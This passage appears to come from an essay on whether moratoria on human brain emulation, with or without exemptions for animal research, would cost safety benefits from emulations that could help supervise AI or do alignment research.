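When a halt begins before AGI, no AGI exists to make up the missing work, so each year of the rule could delay emulation by a full year. Suppose the halt began now, emulation would take 20 years, and such halts last 50 years on average. The loss would then be about 0.6 basis points for a five-year rule, about 2.6 for Metzinger's moratorium until 2050 if it ran its full length, and 6.7 for a permanent ban.

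Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad leaned slightly towards thinking that a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good. One argument for it was that it would give people time to prepare, and one against it was that they might then create digital minds later, when more is at stake. The second argument is especially strong for a rule repealed in an emergency, because the first human emulations would come from teams racing to finish before a fragile halt collapsed. Those teams would have little time for the animal tests that might reveal a flawed model, so their emulations might be less safe than assumed in the figure of 1,000 basis points.

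### Rules that allow animal research

A rule that forbids only human emulation would leave nearly all of today's work unaffected. djbinder thinks it very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before AGI, with or without extra investment. The months that early research might save would therefore come from work on animals and on the rules of plasticity, which could continue. If the government lifted the rule promptly when a halt began, almost nothing of the emulation route would be lost.

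Much the same is true if the halt comes before AGI. Schons expects mouse emulation to succeed in the 2030s and human emulation to follow. A five-year rule on human emulation that began now would probably end before anyone was ready to attempt it.

Allowing animal work does not help if the ban on human emulation is permanent. An emulated mouse cannot supervise an AI system or do alignment research, so the full 10 basis points remain at stake.

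The exemption also conflicts with the purpose of the rule. An emulated mouse might suffer too, and researchers would probably run and discard many flawed versions before one behaved correctly. A government could instead allow brain mapping and recording but ban running the models. This would add little delay if the halt came after AGI, because djbinder's schedule already includes testing a mouse at that stage. The delay could be longer if the halt came before AGI. Schons thinks researchers have to succeed with a brain the size of a fly's before they attempt a mouse or a human, and they cannot find out whether a model works without running it.
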